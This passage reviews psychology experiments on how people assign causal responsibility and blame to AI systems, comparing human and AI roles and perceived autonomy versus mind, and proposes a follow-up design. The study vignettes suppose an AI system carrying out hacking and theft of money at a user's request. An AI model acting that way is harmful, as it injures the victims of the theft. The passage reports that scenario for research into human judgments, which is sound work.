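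Another experiment by Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, with the AI giving the order and a human doing the hacking. A human who ordered the hacking had scored 82 as a cause, but an AI that gave the same order scored about 56. They suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an AI's order, but an AI as much less free to refuse a human's. That is plausible, though people may also be reluctant to hold a machine responsible when they could blame a person instead.

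The most useful experiment for separating thought from action divided the AI in two. A language model interpreted the request and worked out the steps, and a separate tool carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, people gave the tool 78 as a cause and the language model 69, and they blamed the tool more as well. If people held a machine responsible mainly for its thinking, the language model should have come out ahead. (The tool was also closer to the theft, and people often pick the nearest cause.)

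*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that seeing a mind in something means judging only its mental abilities, whereas seeing autonomy in it also means asking whether its position leaves it free to act. People could therefore think an AI very capable without seeing it as autonomous, and still hold its human teammates responsible. However, Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people blamed an AI more when they saw a mind in it, so perceived thought probably affects blame too.

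### A good guess about people

If Etzioni was right that people generalise from one another, the inference starts out sensible. Parents let a child walk to school alone once she can judge the traffic, and adults who can no longer follow their own finances often hand them to somebody else. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people and animals someone knows best look after themselves. Of those 50, 40 plan well, compared with only 10 of the other 50. When she meets another creature that looks after itself, she should think it 80% likely to plan well. She goes wrong only when she applies that figure to something outside the group she learned it from, such as a robot vacuum cleaner.

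Ratings alone cannot show whether people are making this kind of guess or confusing the two ideas, because either would make an independent machine seem more thoughtful. The larger Corion experiments suggest that people are guessing. Participants mostly accepted the description of an assistant that had either autonomy or sentience but not both, which should have baffled anyone who thought the two were the same. In a pilot study, 124 people had also defined the words differently, associating autonomy with independence and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness. Ordinary people may be no more confused than researchers, who have mixed autonomy with intelligence in their own definitions.

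The last Corion experiment left out the labels for autonomy and sentience and produced much the same results, so a description of what the assistant could do was enough to produce them. Product names can still mislead people who have no such description. A driver who knows little about a driver-assistance system beyond its name, "Autopilot", may guess from that name how much the car can do unsupervised.

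None of these experiments varied reasoning and independence separately. A better one would describe four machines to participants. These could be two brilliant theorem provers and two mediocre ones, with one of each pair waiting for problems and the other choosing its own. Participants would judge how clever each machine is and, separately, whether it has aims of its own. Half of them could first spend an hour with machines whose reasoning ability and independence are unrelated. If people have learned to link the two from the humans and animals around them, the link should be weaker in that half.
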